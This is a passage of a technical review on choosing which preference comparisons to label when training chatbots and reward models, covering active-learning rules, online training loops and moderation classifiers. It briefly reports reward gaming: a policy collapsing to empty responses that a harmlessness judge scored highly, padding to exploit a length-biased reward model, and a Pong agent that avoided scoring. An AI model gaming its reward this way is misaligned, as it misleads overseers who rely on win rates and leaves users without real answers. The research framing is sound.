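The fixed pairing did very badly on the reward benchmark, gaining only 0.100. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity. One likely reason is that the reward model can predict every label by recognising which of the two models wrote the response, without judging its quality. The method also requires a large model that is already good at the task, which a developer collecting expert feedback on a new subject may not have.

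DeltaUCB's score of 0.339 on the reward benchmark is probably too high, because Melikidze and colleagues tuned each active rule's settings on the same tests they reported, separately for DPO and for reward modelling. When they repeated the selection with five random seeds, the average gain on the reward benchmark was 0.282 for DeltaUCB and 0.277 for double reversed Thompson sampling, about the same as the 0.278 from random pairs. After DPO, the averages were 0.101 and 0.114, still more than double the gain from random pairs. The evidence therefore supports quality-gap rules for training a chatbot with DPO but not for improving a reward model.

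The DPO result held on three other collections of prompts, where the two rules gained between 0.088 and 0.114 and random choice gained between 0.033 and 0.052. The result depended much more on the training algorithm than on the prompts. With SimPO, a variant of DPO that adjusts for the length of responses, random pairs gained 0.166, more than any rule gained with DPO. Double reversed Thompson sampling gained 0.181 with SimPO, but its lead over random pairs was no larger than the typical variation between runs. A developer who sees poor results from random pairs should try another training algorithm before building a selector. With IPO, another variant of DPO, training on the pairs chosen for maximum information reduced the chatbot's accuracy on school mathematics from 76% to almost zero.

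The selector in this experiment was not weak, because its ensemble used features from a 4-billion-parameter model already trained as a reward model. It could therefore identify bad responses from the first batch onward. The candidate responses also varied far more than 30 responses from one chatbot would. A developer who can generate responses only with the current policy will find smaller gaps between responses, whichever selection rule they use.

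### Why reward models and chatbots need different pairs

When one response is obviously better, labeling the pair adds almost no information for training a reward model. The Fisher information contains the factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that one response is preferred to the other, and this factor is near zero when $p$ is near 0 or 1. Selection rules for reward models therefore avoid pairs whose responses differ greatly in reward.

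The chatbot is a separate network, and what the selector already knows does not carry over to it. At the start of DPO, its implicit rewards are all zero, so every comparison has a weight of ½ in the gradient, however obvious the answer. The labels on an obvious pair also agree with one another. If people prefer the first response with probability $p$, the average push towards it in the first step is proportional to

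$$\tfrac{1}{2}p - \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) = p - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

This is 0.48 for a pair on which 98% of people agree, and 0.05 for a pair on which they split 55 to 45. On average, one label on the obvious pair therefore moves the chatbot nearly ten times as far in the preferred direction, even before counting the greater contrast between the responses. The advantage shrinks as the chatbot learns to prefer the better response, because training then gives such pairs less weight. This may be one reason the quality-gap rules made most of their gains in the first 10,000 comparisons.

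In Melikidze and colleagues' experiment, a single language model supplied all the labels, so disagreement between people could not affect the results, and the contrast between responses must explain more of the gain. With human labellers, the case for choosing pairs with large gaps should be stronger, because people would also label those pairs more consistently.

A developer who plans to use reinforcement learning, by contrast, needs a reward model that can tell fairly good responses apart, because most of the chatbot's responses will be fairly good as it improves. Comparisons between excellent and terrible answers are poor training data for this, because almost any sign of quality will distinguish the two answers.

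A judge's score on a reward benchmark may not predict how useful its labels are for training. Melikidze and colleagues considered using a specialised reward model as the judge because it scored 0.839 on RewardBench 2, compared with 0.744 for Qwen 3 235B. But in early experiments, chatbots trained on the reward model's labels were significantly worse, so the team kept Qwen as the judge. A developer choosing a selection rule should test it on the kind of model that the labels will be used to train.

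### Repeats within a batch

A batch with only one pair per prompt can still be repetitive, because users ask the same question in many ways. The selector scores the whole pool before choosing a batch and does not update the scores until the labels arrive. If ten prompts about cooked rice all have high epistemic uncertainty, all ten can enter the batch, even though labeling one might remove most of the uncertainty about the other nine.

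Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, identify this as one reason why Gleave and Irving's ensemble did no better than random choice. Calculating the joint information in every possible batch would take far too long, so their method, BAL-PM, adds a term for the diversity of the prompts:

$$\hat{U}(x, y_1, y_2) + \beta\, \hat{H}(X_{\text{labelled}} \cup \{x\})$$

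$\hat{U}$ is the BALD score from an ensemble of small networks on a frozen language model. $\hat{H}$ estimates the entropy of the labelled prompts' features, which is high when the prompts are spread widely, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two.

The usual way to estimate this entropy uses the distance from each labelled prompt to its nearest labelled neighbours, which is unreliable when there are few labels. With three labelled prompts, the nearest neighbours may be about entirely different subjects, so a crowded part of the pool can look empty. In the extreme case, the selector would pick exact duplicates. Melo and colleagues instead measure distances over the whole pool, which is available from the start. For each candidate, the part of the entropy that matters is

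$$e(x) = \log D(x) - \frac{1}{d}\,\psi\big(n(x) + 1\big)$$

where $D(x)$ is twice the distance to the $k$-th nearest prompt in the combined pool and labelled set, $n(x)$ is the number of labelled or chosen prompts within that distance of $x$, and $d$ is the number of features. The digamma function $\psi$ behaves much like a logarithm. After each pick, the selector raises $n$ for the prompts nearby and leaves everything else unchanged, so building a batch takes little computation.

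Suppose there are two features, $\beta$ is 0.2, and $D$ is 1 for every candidate. Two versions of the rice question each have a BALD score of 0.35, and a question about tax has 0.30. With no labelled prompts nearby, the entropy term adds 0.06 to each, so the rice questions tie at 0.41 and one of them is chosen first. This raises the count near the other rice question to one and lowers its total to 0.31, so the tax question, still at 0.36, is chosen next.

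The counts matter less with more features. The first chosen neighbour lowers $e(x)$ by exactly $1/d$, which is 0.5 with two features but only 0.0002 with 4,096. With features taken directly from a language model, any reduction in repetition would therefore have to come mostly from $\log D(x)$, which favours prompts in sparse parts of the pool. This term also favours odd prompts, as uncertainty sampling does. A developer using this formula should compress the features first or check that the counts change the batches.

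BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random choice on the Reddit summaries and 68% fewer on summaries of news articles. People provided these labels, so the result is stronger evidence than most in this area. Gleave and Irving found no benefit on the same Reddit task, but Melo and colleagues changed the uncertainty estimate as well as adding the diversity term, so the diversity term may not explain all of the difference. They measured success by the log-likelihood of people's choices, which rewards accurate probabilities, so the savings might differ for a developer who only needs to predict which response people prefer.

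Melikidze and colleagues' experiment could not show this benefit, because it used every prompt exactly once and chose only the response pairs. A system could use BAL-PM's entropy term to choose a varied set of prompts, then pick a response pair for each with a rule suited to the training method.

### What the guarantees assume

Some methods have a proven limit on the number of labels they need. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, Ji, He and Gu (2025) prove that their method needs at most on the order of $d^2/\Delta^2$ labels, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $d$ is the number of features and $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in reward, over all prompts, between the best response and a worse one. According to Melo and colleagues, the method estimates the reward gaps optimistically, selects responses with the smallest gap and uses an uncertainty estimate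 to reduce the number of labels it requests.

The formula shows how the number of labels grows but not how many a project needs. With a gap of 0.5, $d^2/\Delta^2$ is 400 for 10 features and four million for 1,000. The bound also has a constant that could be large. In experiments, Ji and colleagues' practical version, ADPO, matched ordinary DPO with about half as many labels, but the theorem does not cover fine-tuning a full language model.

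Zhao and Jun assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, that people's choices follow a known formula such as Bradley–Terry, and that no pair is an exact tie. Their main algorithm begins with a warm-up, whose length depends on how one-sided people's preferences can be, and the developer has to know this limit in advance. With 10 features, a pool of 1,000 pairs, a 5% chance of failure and no preference stronger than 90%, their formula gives a warm-up of about ten million labels. At the end, the algorithm collects new labels on every comparison it chose in its main phase, because the proof only holds if earlier answers don't influence which data the final model trains on. For their simulation with 15 features, Zhao and Jun used a practical version with a warm-up of 75 labels.

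They also propose a simpler greedy rule, which picks the pair with the highest value of

$$D(z) - |\hat{\theta}^{\top} z|$$

where $z$ is the difference between the two responses' features, $|\hat{\theta}^{\top} z|$ is the estimated reward gap and $D(z)$ is the margin of error on that gap. The result is positive only if either response could still be better. If the ranges in the rice example add up, the margin for C and D is 1.8 and their gap is 1.0, which leaves 0.8. A and B have 0.5, and every other pair is below zero.

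Zhao and Jun prove that this can save many labels when only a few pairs are close. In their example, each of $d$ pairs tests a different feature, and every reward gap is 1 except one small gap, $\epsilon$. A rule that only reduces the widest margin needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels, while the greedy rule needs on the order of $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and a smallest gap of 0.1, the greedy rule needs 200 labels instead of 10,000, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

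The greedy rule also did best on a dataset of people's preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, with features from a frozen 2-billion-parameter model. Uncertainty sampling lagged at first and then nearly caught up, which is consistent with the cold-start problem. In a simulation with 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones, uncertainty sampling did worst because it kept choosing the hard pairs, which all tested much the same combination of features. That simulation used the practical version of the main algorithm and counted how many pairs had a gap larger than the margin of error. The algorithm is designed to maximise something close to this count, so the size of its lead is weak evidence of how well it would work for chatbots.

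How a weak selector breaks these assumptions depends on why it is weak. If it has seen few labels, the margins of error may be wrong, which is why the proof needs such a long warm-up. If it is small, its features may miss something people care about, as in the invented-citation example, and the true reward is then not a weighted sum of those features. Fine-tuning the selector between rounds could add the missing feature, but it would break the assumption that the features are fixed.

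Overconfidence most harms rules that look for close pairs. The earlier reward model's length bias gave a wrong answer a three-point lead. If the model also estimated its margin of error at one point, the greedy rule would score the pair at −2 and would not choose it while any pair remained in doubt. A quality-gap rule would rank the same pair near the top, and a person would then expose the mistake by choosing the correct answer.

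Quality-gap rules may therefore suit an overconfident selector better than uncertainty sampling, because they have people check its most confident predictions. If people don't care about length, the chosen pairs will be roughly as good as random ones, though they will take longer to read. Melikidze and colleagues' selector was too well trained to test this, and Guo, Li and colleagues' small reward models had also finished training before they chose any prompts. It is still unknown whether the advantage holds for a selector trained on only a hundred comparisons.

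## What happens when selection runs inside a training loop

In most of the experiments on photographs and text, the selector chose from a fixed pool. When a chatbot is being trained, the pool consists of the chatbot's own responses, so every update to the policy changes what the selector can choose from.

Suppose the company trains its chatbot against the reward model that learned to add 0.02 points per word. Three things then change together:

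- The responses on offer change, because the chatbot learns to write longer replies and the next pool contains few short ones.
- The errors that matter change. If the average reply grows from 150 to 400 words, the reward model's mistakes about 400-word replies start to determine what the chatbot learns next, although they hardly mattered before.
- The selector changes, because each new batch of comparisons alters the reward model. Its scores for last week's pairs are out of date.

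The loop also helps expose the reward model's mistakes, which is the selector's job. Training pushes the chatbot towards responses that the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. Once the chatbot has learned to pad its answers, padded answers fill the pool, and people comparing random pairs will often reject the longer one. With a fixed pool, uncertainty sampling ranked the comparison that would have exposed this bias towards length near the bottom of its list. Random choice should therefore be a stronger baseline inside a loop than outside one.

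Training makes the chatbot write more of the responses that the reward model overrates and fewer of those it underrates. Suppose the reward model underrates short, correct answers, and their share of the chatbot's responses falls from 20% to 1% during training. If the chatbot writes 16 responses to a prompt, the chance that at least one is short and correct falls from 97% to 15%. An acquisition rule can only choose among those 16, so it would usually have no short, correct answer to pick.

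### Offline, periodic and online collection

Asghari and colleagues compared three ways to time label collection for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. They collected one comparison for each of 200,000 training prompts, in 3,125 batches of 64.

| Scheme | Policy that writes the responses | Versions of the policy that get labels | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy | 1 | Once, after all the labels are in |
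| Periodic | The policy from the latest retraining | 8 | From the starting weights, on all labels so far, after every 400 batches |
| Online | The current policy | 3,125 | A small adjustment after every batch |

Offline collection is the simplest to organise, but the labels cover only what the chatbot wrote before training. Periodic collection keeps the labels closer to the current policy. Shorter periods work better but take more computation, because each retraining starts from scratch. With eight retrainings, the developer processes about 4.6 times as many comparisons as in a single pass. Retraining from scratch after every batch would raise that to about 1,560 times, so online collection is practical only if the developer updates the existing models instead.

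Online training has a problem of its own. In Asghari and colleagues' tests, earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then got much worse. Their own algorithm avoids this with a small change to the policy's update. For a pair of responses, let $p$ be the reward model's probability that the first one wins. Apart from a penalty for moving too fast, the update makes the first response more likely in proportion to

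$$p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$$

and treats the second response in the same way, with $1-p$ in place of $p$. The small positive number $\epsilon$ is the *affirmative nudge*. If $p$ is 0.7 and $\epsilon$ is zero, training pushes the first response up by 0.2 and the second down by 0.2. With an $\epsilon$ of 0.05, the pushes are 0.25 up and 0.15 down. A plausible reason why this helps is that pushing a response down doesn't control which other text becomes more likely, and that text could be nonsense.

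### Robots and Atari games

Researchers got mixed results from selection in training loops well before they tried it with chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. People compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour. A reward model trained on their answers while the agent trained on the reward model's scores and people continued to compare new clips. To choose the clips, the selector drew ten times as many pairs as people would see and kept those on which three reward models disagreed most.

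Christiano and colleagues then removed one part of the system at a time, using labels computed from each task's true reward. In some tasks, the agent did better when the selector picked pairs at random. The disagreement rule still seems to have helped on balance, going by Gleave and Irving's count, but each curve averages only three to five runs.

Collecting all the labels at the start was more clearly harmful. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to very long rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the task, and there were no new labels to correct it when the agent's behaviour changed. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training.

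"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" collected some labels before training and the rest at a declining rate during it. In the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained agent. In the Atari games, 500 of the 5,500 labels did, and by 50 million frames the labelling rate had fallen to about an eleventh of its initial value. The Atari reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, so that comparisons of the agent's current behaviour had enough weight. A developer selecting from a fixed pool would have no reason to discard old labels in this way.

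Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) dropped active selection in a follow-up project, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They found that selecting by ensemble disagreement did no better than random choice and slowed updates to the reward model. Slower updates are a particular disadvantage in a loop because the agent trains longer on out-of-date rewards.

Ibarz and colleagues gained much more by improving the pool of clips. They first trained the agent to imitate recordings of a human player, which typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which random play almost never achieves anything, an agent trained on preferences alone made no progress. Nearly all of its clips would have shown equally useless behaviour, so choosing among them would have helped little.

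Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, improved the early pool without recordings. Before anyone compares clips, their agent explores by itself. It gets a reward for reaching situations unlike those it has already seen:

$$r(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{k} \rVert$$

Here $s$ is the current situation and $s^k$ is its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the stored ones. This step makes the pool more varied, whereas coverage rules spread the labels over an existing pool. In a second step, the system recomputes the rewards for all of the agent's stored experience whenever new labels change the reward model, so the agent can keep learning from old behaviour without using outdated rewards. Both steps improved results on Quadruped, a task in which a four-legged robot learns to walk.

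Lee and colleagues also compared acquisition rules. On Quadruped, with 1,400 labels, both entropy and ensemble disagreement beat random choice. They made no difference on the simpler Walker and Cheetah tasks. On the robot-arm tasks, they made little difference for opening a window or closing a drawer but generally helped somewhat on harder tasks. One likely reason is that random choice was already sufficient for the easy tasks.

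*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark from much the same team, tested these rules with several kinds of simulated imperfect rater. One gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, one paid most attention to the end of each clip, and one declared a tie when two clips were nearly equal. Agents often did badly when the rater gave wrong answers. On Quadruped, uncertainty-based rules again did best, while coverage was no better than random choice and took longer to compute. The pool was probably varied enough already, because all the agents had explored before labelling began.

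Uncertainty-based rules also produced more ties than the others in *B-Pref*, but the agents trained on those labels did best. Raters in that test could say that two clips were equal, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier point that near-ties waste labels. A "tie" label gives the reward model direct evidence that the gap between the clips is close to zero. If raters have to choose a winner, the label for that pair is close to a coin flip, and it would take many such labels to provide the same information. A company that uses uncertainty sampling should therefore let its raters answer "tie".

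In *B-Pref*, where labels kept arriving during training, doubling or halving the first batch while keeping the total fixed made little difference on most tasks. A developer can therefore start with a modest first batch and save some of the labelling budget for behaviour that appears later in training.

### A tenfold saving and its two causes

The most impressive result for selection in a chatbot's training loop comes from Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind (March 2026). Their full algorithm updates the models online. From 16 responses to each prompt, it sends the rater the pair on which its hundred small reward networks disagree most. With fewer than 20,000 of the rater's choices, it did as well as offline training with 200,000.

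The measure was the win rate, the average probability over 1,000 new prompts that the rater would prefer the trained chatbot's response to the starting model's. The rater was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model than the chatbot.

This tenfold saving is not the benefit of selection alone, because offline training differs from the full algorithm in timing as well. The relevant random baseline is the paper's online arm. It also generates 16 responses per prompt and updates after every batch, but it sends a random two of the 16 to the rater. The total saving is therefore a product of two factors:

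$$\frac{\text{offline labels}}{\text{full algorithm's labels}} = \frac{\text{offline labels}}{\text{online labels}} \times \frac{\text{online labels}}{\text{full algorithm's labels}}$$

The second factor is the gain from selection. If the online arm needed 50,000 choices to reach the same win rate, online updating would account for a factor of 4 and selection for 2.5. If it needed 25,000, the factors would be 8 and 1.25. These numbers are invented, because Asghari and colleagues show the gap between the two arms only as curves. They conclude that online updating and selection both produce very large gains, but they don't state how many labels selection saves by itself.

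The comparison between the two online arms is fairly clean. The full algorithm has a larger network on top of the reward model's backbone, but a larger network did not improve the other arms. However, the chosen pair trains the reward model and is also one of the pairs used to train the policy, so some of the gain might come from giving the policy responses that differ more from each other.

The first factor, "online updating", is harder to interpret because its gain includes the effects of other differences between the arms. The offline arm trains its policy on random pairs of responses. The online arm also trains on the responses with the highest and lowest estimated rewards, uses additional unlabeled prompts, and includes the affirmative nudge. A company that only collected its labels more often should therefore expect a smaller gain.

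Asghari and colleagues also project a 1,000-fold saving, which is an extrapolation. They fit both win-rate curves with

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where $n$ is the number of choices, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each algorithm. They then extend the curves to a million choices for the full algorithm and a billion for offline training. The experiment had 200,000 training prompts, so these are 5 and 5,000 times as many labels as it could have collected.

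The tenfold saving at 20,000 choices was measured, but the 1,000-fold saving at a million is extrapolated far beyond the data and is very sensitive to the slopes of the two curves. Setting the curves equal shows that the saving grows as $n$ to the power $b_1/b_2 - 1$, where $b_1$ is the slope for the full algorithm and $b_2$ is the slope for offline training. A 1,000-fold saving requires $b_1$ to be about 2.2 times $b_2$. If the ratio were 1.9, the saving would be about 340-fold. The formula also assumes that both algorithms would eventually win every comparison. If the full algorithm levelled off at a lower win rate, the saving would stop growing, and if only offline training levelled off, no number of offline labels would be enough to catch up.

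### When random choice did as well

A month later, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reported almost the opposite result for chatbots trained online with DPO. The paper compared random selection with Muldrew and colleagues' rule, which first picks prompts with high entropy and then response pairs with a large gap in implicit reward. Both methods used the same number of labels.

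The experiments covered three tasks: giving harmless answers, giving helpful answers, and following general instructions. Each task had 10,000 training examples. The policies were Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a small and fairly weak reward model, through the stronger Skywork and the safety-focused Beaver-7B, to three versions of GPT-5. Oh and colleagues measured each policy's win rate against its starting version and its accuracy on seven standard tests of general ability. They ran each combination with three random seeds.

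Selection gave no consistent gain in win rate. Of the 27 combinations of task, policy and judge, random choice had the higher average in 17 and active selection in 10. Many of these differences are smaller than the variation between runs. With the GPT-5 judges, though, random choice was ahead every time:

| Task | Policy | Judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% |
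| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |

A win rate of 50% means no improvement over the starting model. On the instruction task, training on the actively selected comparisons therefore barely improved the chatbot in these judges' view. Across these six cases, the selection rule did worse than random selection.

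Active selection also slowed training. One cycle of choosing comparisons and updating the policy took 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds with random choice, because active selection had to generate and score more candidate responses. If a GPU costs $3 an hour, the extra 172 seconds cost about 14 cents per cycle, which is a lot compared with the cost of an automatic judge but little compared with the cost of having people read long answers. Selection adds much less time in Asghari and colleagues' online arms, which already generate 16 responses so that the policy can train on the best and worst of them. With human labellers, the more important objection to the DPO rule is that it didn't improve the chatbot.

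### Collapses in general ability

The exception that Oh and colleagues emphasise is Gemma-2B on the harmlessness task. With Beaver as the judge, its accuracy on the general tests fell by an average of 9.6 points with random selection but didn't fall with active selection. With DeBERTa, the average drops were 12.4 points with random selection and 0.4 with active selection. The damage was uneven across runs. For Beaver with random selection, the spread between seeds is consistent with one of the three runs losing about 28 points and the other two losing almost nothing.

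In one failed Gemma-2B run with Beaver as the judge, the average response shrank from 206 characters to 59 after 200 training steps and to 4 after 300. From step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty. The win rate still rose above 70%, because an empty response can't be harmful and Beaver scored it higher than many real answers. A selector can't fix this once every response in the pool is empty.

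It is less clear that active selection prevents such collapses in general. These are all the combinations in which average accuracy fell by more than 9 points in either arm:

| Task | Policy | Judge | Change with random choice | Change with active selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | Beaver | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | DeBERTa | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Harmlessness | Llama-3.2-3B | DeBERTa | −11.5 | −0.9 |
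| Instructions | Llama-3.2-3B | DeBERTa | +1.1 | −9.4 |
| Instructions | Llama-3.2-3B | Skywork | −10.4 | −0.7 |
| Instructions | Qwen3-1.7B | Skywork | −9.4 | −9.5 |
| Instructions | Gemma-2B | Skywork | −9.6 | −9.4 |

Large drops occurred six times with random choice and three times with active selection. If each drop reflects a single collapsed run, chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to active selection about a quarter of the time. Gemma-2B collapsed under both methods on the instruction task. It is therefore reasonable to hypothesise that active selection protects against collapse, but the evidence is too weak for a developer to rely on it.

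If the effect is real, it may come from weaker training. The rule picks pairs with a large gap in implicit reward, and DPO gives these less weight than close pairs unless the policy is usually wrong about them. The chatbot would then stay closer to its starting version, which would explain both the lower win rates and the smaller losses of ability. With GPT-5-mini as the judge on harmlessness, all three policies did better on the general tests after active selection but had lower win rates. Training on randomly selected pairs with a lower learning rate would test this explanation. If that also avoided the collapses, the developer could get the same protection without a selector.

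Asghari and colleagues report only win rates, so their results don't show whether the chatbot kept its general ability. Teams that run such a loop should test general ability separately, because the win rate can keep rising while the chatbot stops answering.

### Why the two results differ

Part of the disagreement disappears when the baselines match. The tenfold saving is relative to offline training, while Oh and colleagues compared selection with random choice inside an online loop. In both studies, online training on random pairs did well. The remaining question is why choosing pairs improved on it in one study but not in the other, and the studies differ in several ways at once:

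| | Asghari and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the policy | 9 billion parameters | About 2 to 7 billion |
| What the selector chooses | A pair of responses for every prompt | Prompts, then pairs |
| How it scores pairs | Disagreement among 100 reward networks | Gap in the policy's own implicit reward |
| How labels train the policy | Through a reward model | Directly, with DPO |
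| Size of the training set | 200,000 prompts | 10,000 examples |

Oh and colleagues favour an explanation based on pretraining: modern language models, they suggest, need only a little steering, and a capable policy produces such a useful mix of responses that random pairs are hard to improve on. This may be part of the answer, but it doesn't explain why the two studies differ. The policy that benefited from selection was larger than any of theirs, so if selection helps more capable policies less, their smaller policies should have benefited more. They tested no model above 7 billion parameters and leave open what would happen at 70 billion or more.

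The acquisition rule is a more likely cause. A large gap in implicit reward means the policy is confident, whereas disagreement among reward networks suggests a lack of data. The DPO rule also can't rank pairs before the first update. Because it chooses prompts as well as pairs, it can concentrate the labels on a few kinds of prompt, such as those with long answers. Asghari and colleagues' selector takes one pair from every prompt, so it keeps the same mix of topics as random selection.

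The quality of the uncertainty estimate may matter as much as the formula. The DPO rule relies on a single network's scores, whereas the hundred reward networks are designed to differ where labels are scarce. But neither study measured whether its scores predicted the selector's errors, so this explanation is untested.

The training method could also explain the difference, even with a good selector. With a reward model, a comparison only needs to be informative. The reward model learns from it and then scores thousands of other responses, and the policy trains mainly on those with the highest and lowest scores. With DPO, the same pair has to be informative for the selector and also a good example for the policy to imitate. Melikidze and colleagues' results for the most uncertain pairs are consistent with this explanation, although many of those pairs contained poor responses from small models,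 which would be less of a problem with a single policy.

Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy without a reward model. Their best version did somewhat better than offline training but much worse than their online algorithm, which shows that the labels were more useful with a reward model in their loop. They didn't compare selected pairs with random ones in the version without a reward model, so these results don't show whether selection needs one.

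An experiment that crossed the selection rules with the training methods would separate these explanations. It would use one policy, the same prompts, 16 responses to each and one comparison per prompt, with six arms:

| Rule for choosing the pair | Training with DPO | Training through a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Baseline | Baseline |
| Largest gap in implicit reward | Close to Oh and colleagues | New |
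| Greatest disagreement among reward networks | New | Close to Asghari and colleagues |

In the DPO column, the reward networks would train on the same comparisons but would only choose pairs, so the policy would never train on their scores. If disagreement beat random choice in both columns, the acquisition rule would explain most of the conflict. If disagreement beat random choice only with a reward model, the training method would be the cause. If no rule beat random choice in either column, the team could repeat the experiment with a larger policy and more labels. Adding an arm that also chooses prompts would show whether choosing prompts does harm.

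If there is money for only one new arm, DPO with selection by disagreement among reward networks is the most informative choice. It changes Oh and colleagues' selector but keeps their training method, and their random-selection arm already provides most of the baseline.

### Models in place of people

Both 2026 studies used a model instead of people to label responses, and each used the same model to evaluate the results. A chatbot that learns to exploit the judge's quirks therefore gets a higher win rate, as the empty responses did. Independent human ratings of the final chatbots would reveal this, even if a model still supplied the training labels.

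The older experiments by Christiano and colleagues compared labels from people with computed ones. In the robotics tasks, human labels ranged from half as useful as computed ones to equally useful, and on one task they were better. In most Atari games, human labels worked about as well as the same number of computed ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer computed ones. Christiano and colleagues suspected that the shortfall came from raters' mistakes, disagreements between raters and uneven working hours. If most of the labels arrive during one short stretch of training, those labels describe only the agent's behaviour at that stage, however carefully the selector chose them.

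Human labelling also limits how often the models can update. At 64 comparisons per update, 20,000 comparisons allow about 313 updates. If 64 people worked in parallel and each comparison took two minutes, the labelling would take at least ten hours, and training would pause during each batch until the slowest rater finished. Christiano and colleagues avoided the wait by letting the agent train while people were still labelling, but the labels then applied to a slightly older version of the agent. A company could start with larger batches and update more often only if the chatbot's responses change noticeably between updates.

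## Finding rare harmful behaviour with few labels

Random selection works badly when nearly every label is the same, though it is hard to beat on ordinary preference data. If one chatbot response in 1,000 is harmful, labelling 1,000 random responses finds one harmful example on average, with a 37% chance ($0.999^{1000}$) of finding none. Collecting 100 harmful examples would take about 100,000 labels. Choosing which responses to label can therefore help far more here, as it did with Lewis and Gale's rare headlines.

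### How a poor classifier improves a batch

A classifier can be wrong about most of what it flags and still be very useful for selection. Let $\pi$ be the share of the pool that is harmful, $t$ the share of harmful responses that the classifier flags, and $f$ the share of harmless ones. The hit rate, meaning the share of flagged responses that really are harmful, is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

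When harm is rare and a classifier flags far more harmless responses than harmful ones, the fraction of flagged responses that are harmful is close to $\pi t/f$. Here $\pi$ is the fraction of all responses that are harmful, and $t$ and $f$ are the fractions of harmful and harmless responses that the classifier flags. If it flags half of the harmful responses and 1% of the harmless ones, a flagged response is nearly fifty times as likely to be harmful as one chosen at random.

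Suppose a company has a million responses, of which 1,000 are harmful in three different ways (all figures invented). It has enough money for 1,000 labels:

| Kind of response | Number in the pool | Number flagged | Expected among 1,000 random responses | Expected among 1,000 flagged responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open abuse | 600 | 450 | 0.6 | 43 |
| Dangerous medical advice in a friendly tone | 300 | 45 | 0.3 | 4 |
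| Code with a hidden security flaw | 100 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 9,990 | 999 | 953 |

More than 95% of the flags are false alarms, but people find 47 harmful responses instead of one. They find no flawed code, however many flagged responses they label. Retraining may not help them find it, because 43 of the 47 new examples are abuse and the classifier will mainly get better at recognising abuse. Its rising hit rate will look like progress, but it will still miss the flawed code.

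As with small proxy models, only the order of the scores matters. *Improving traffic sign recognition by active search* (2021) chose the video frames that a classifier rated most likely to contain a rare sign. This worked very well even though the estimated probabilities were very low for most of the rare classes, including in the chosen frames. When hardly any response scores above 0.5, uncertainty sampling often picks a similar batch, because the responses nearest to 0.5 are also the highest-scoring ones.

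The classifier needs some examples of the harm to start from. *Exemplar Guided Active Learning* (2020) warns that when a class is extremely rare, uncertainty-based rules may use up the whole budget before labellers see one example. One remedy it describes is to have labellers look for examples themselves, for instance with a search engine. Searching for an example takes longer than labelling one response, but far less time than finding an example by random labelling. If one response in 1,000 is harmful and each label takes two minutes, random labelling takes about 33 hours on average to find one.

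### OpenAI's moderation classifier

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built a classifier for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Only 0.04% of the sampled user prompts involved self-harm, and 0.017% contained threatening hate. Finding one example by random labelling would take about 2,500 labels for self-harm and 5,900 for threatening hate.

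They trained the first model on public datasets. Few of these covered self-harm or very graphic violence, so they had GPT-3 write examples. A template specified the narrator, the type of text and a word to include, each chosen at random for variety. Some prompts also banned the phrase "self-harm", presumably so that the classifier couldn't rely on it. People then labelled the generated texts.

This start was weak, partly because public examples tend to be short posts and real prompts are much longer. Markov and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a classifier that ranks every harmful text above every harmless one. A model trained on 90,000 public examples scored 0.063 for self-harm. They raised this to 0.281 without new labels by also training the model to produce features that a second network could not use to distinguish public text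 from real traffic. When they added 69,000 synthetic examples and 60,000 labelled texts from real traffic, ordinary training reached 0.621, and training against the second network made little difference.

In each round, the current model scored a large random sample of real traffic, and three selection rules ran side by side:

- One picked texts at random, so that part of the labelled set kept the same mix as the traffic.
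- One picked at random among texts that scored above a threshold for some category.
- One picked the texts with scores closest to 0.5.

They then made the combined batch more varied by sampling from each group of texts with the same metadata in proportion to the square root of the group's size. A source with 100 times as many candidates as another would get about ten times as many places.

To test the whole procedure, Markov and colleagues trained two models from the same 6,000 public examples. One then got texts chosen by this procedure and the other got random texts, about 2,000 in each of three rounds. The last two columns convert the reported rates into approximate counts:

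| Category | Random texts | Selected texts | Examples in 6,000 random labels | Examples in 6,000 selected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
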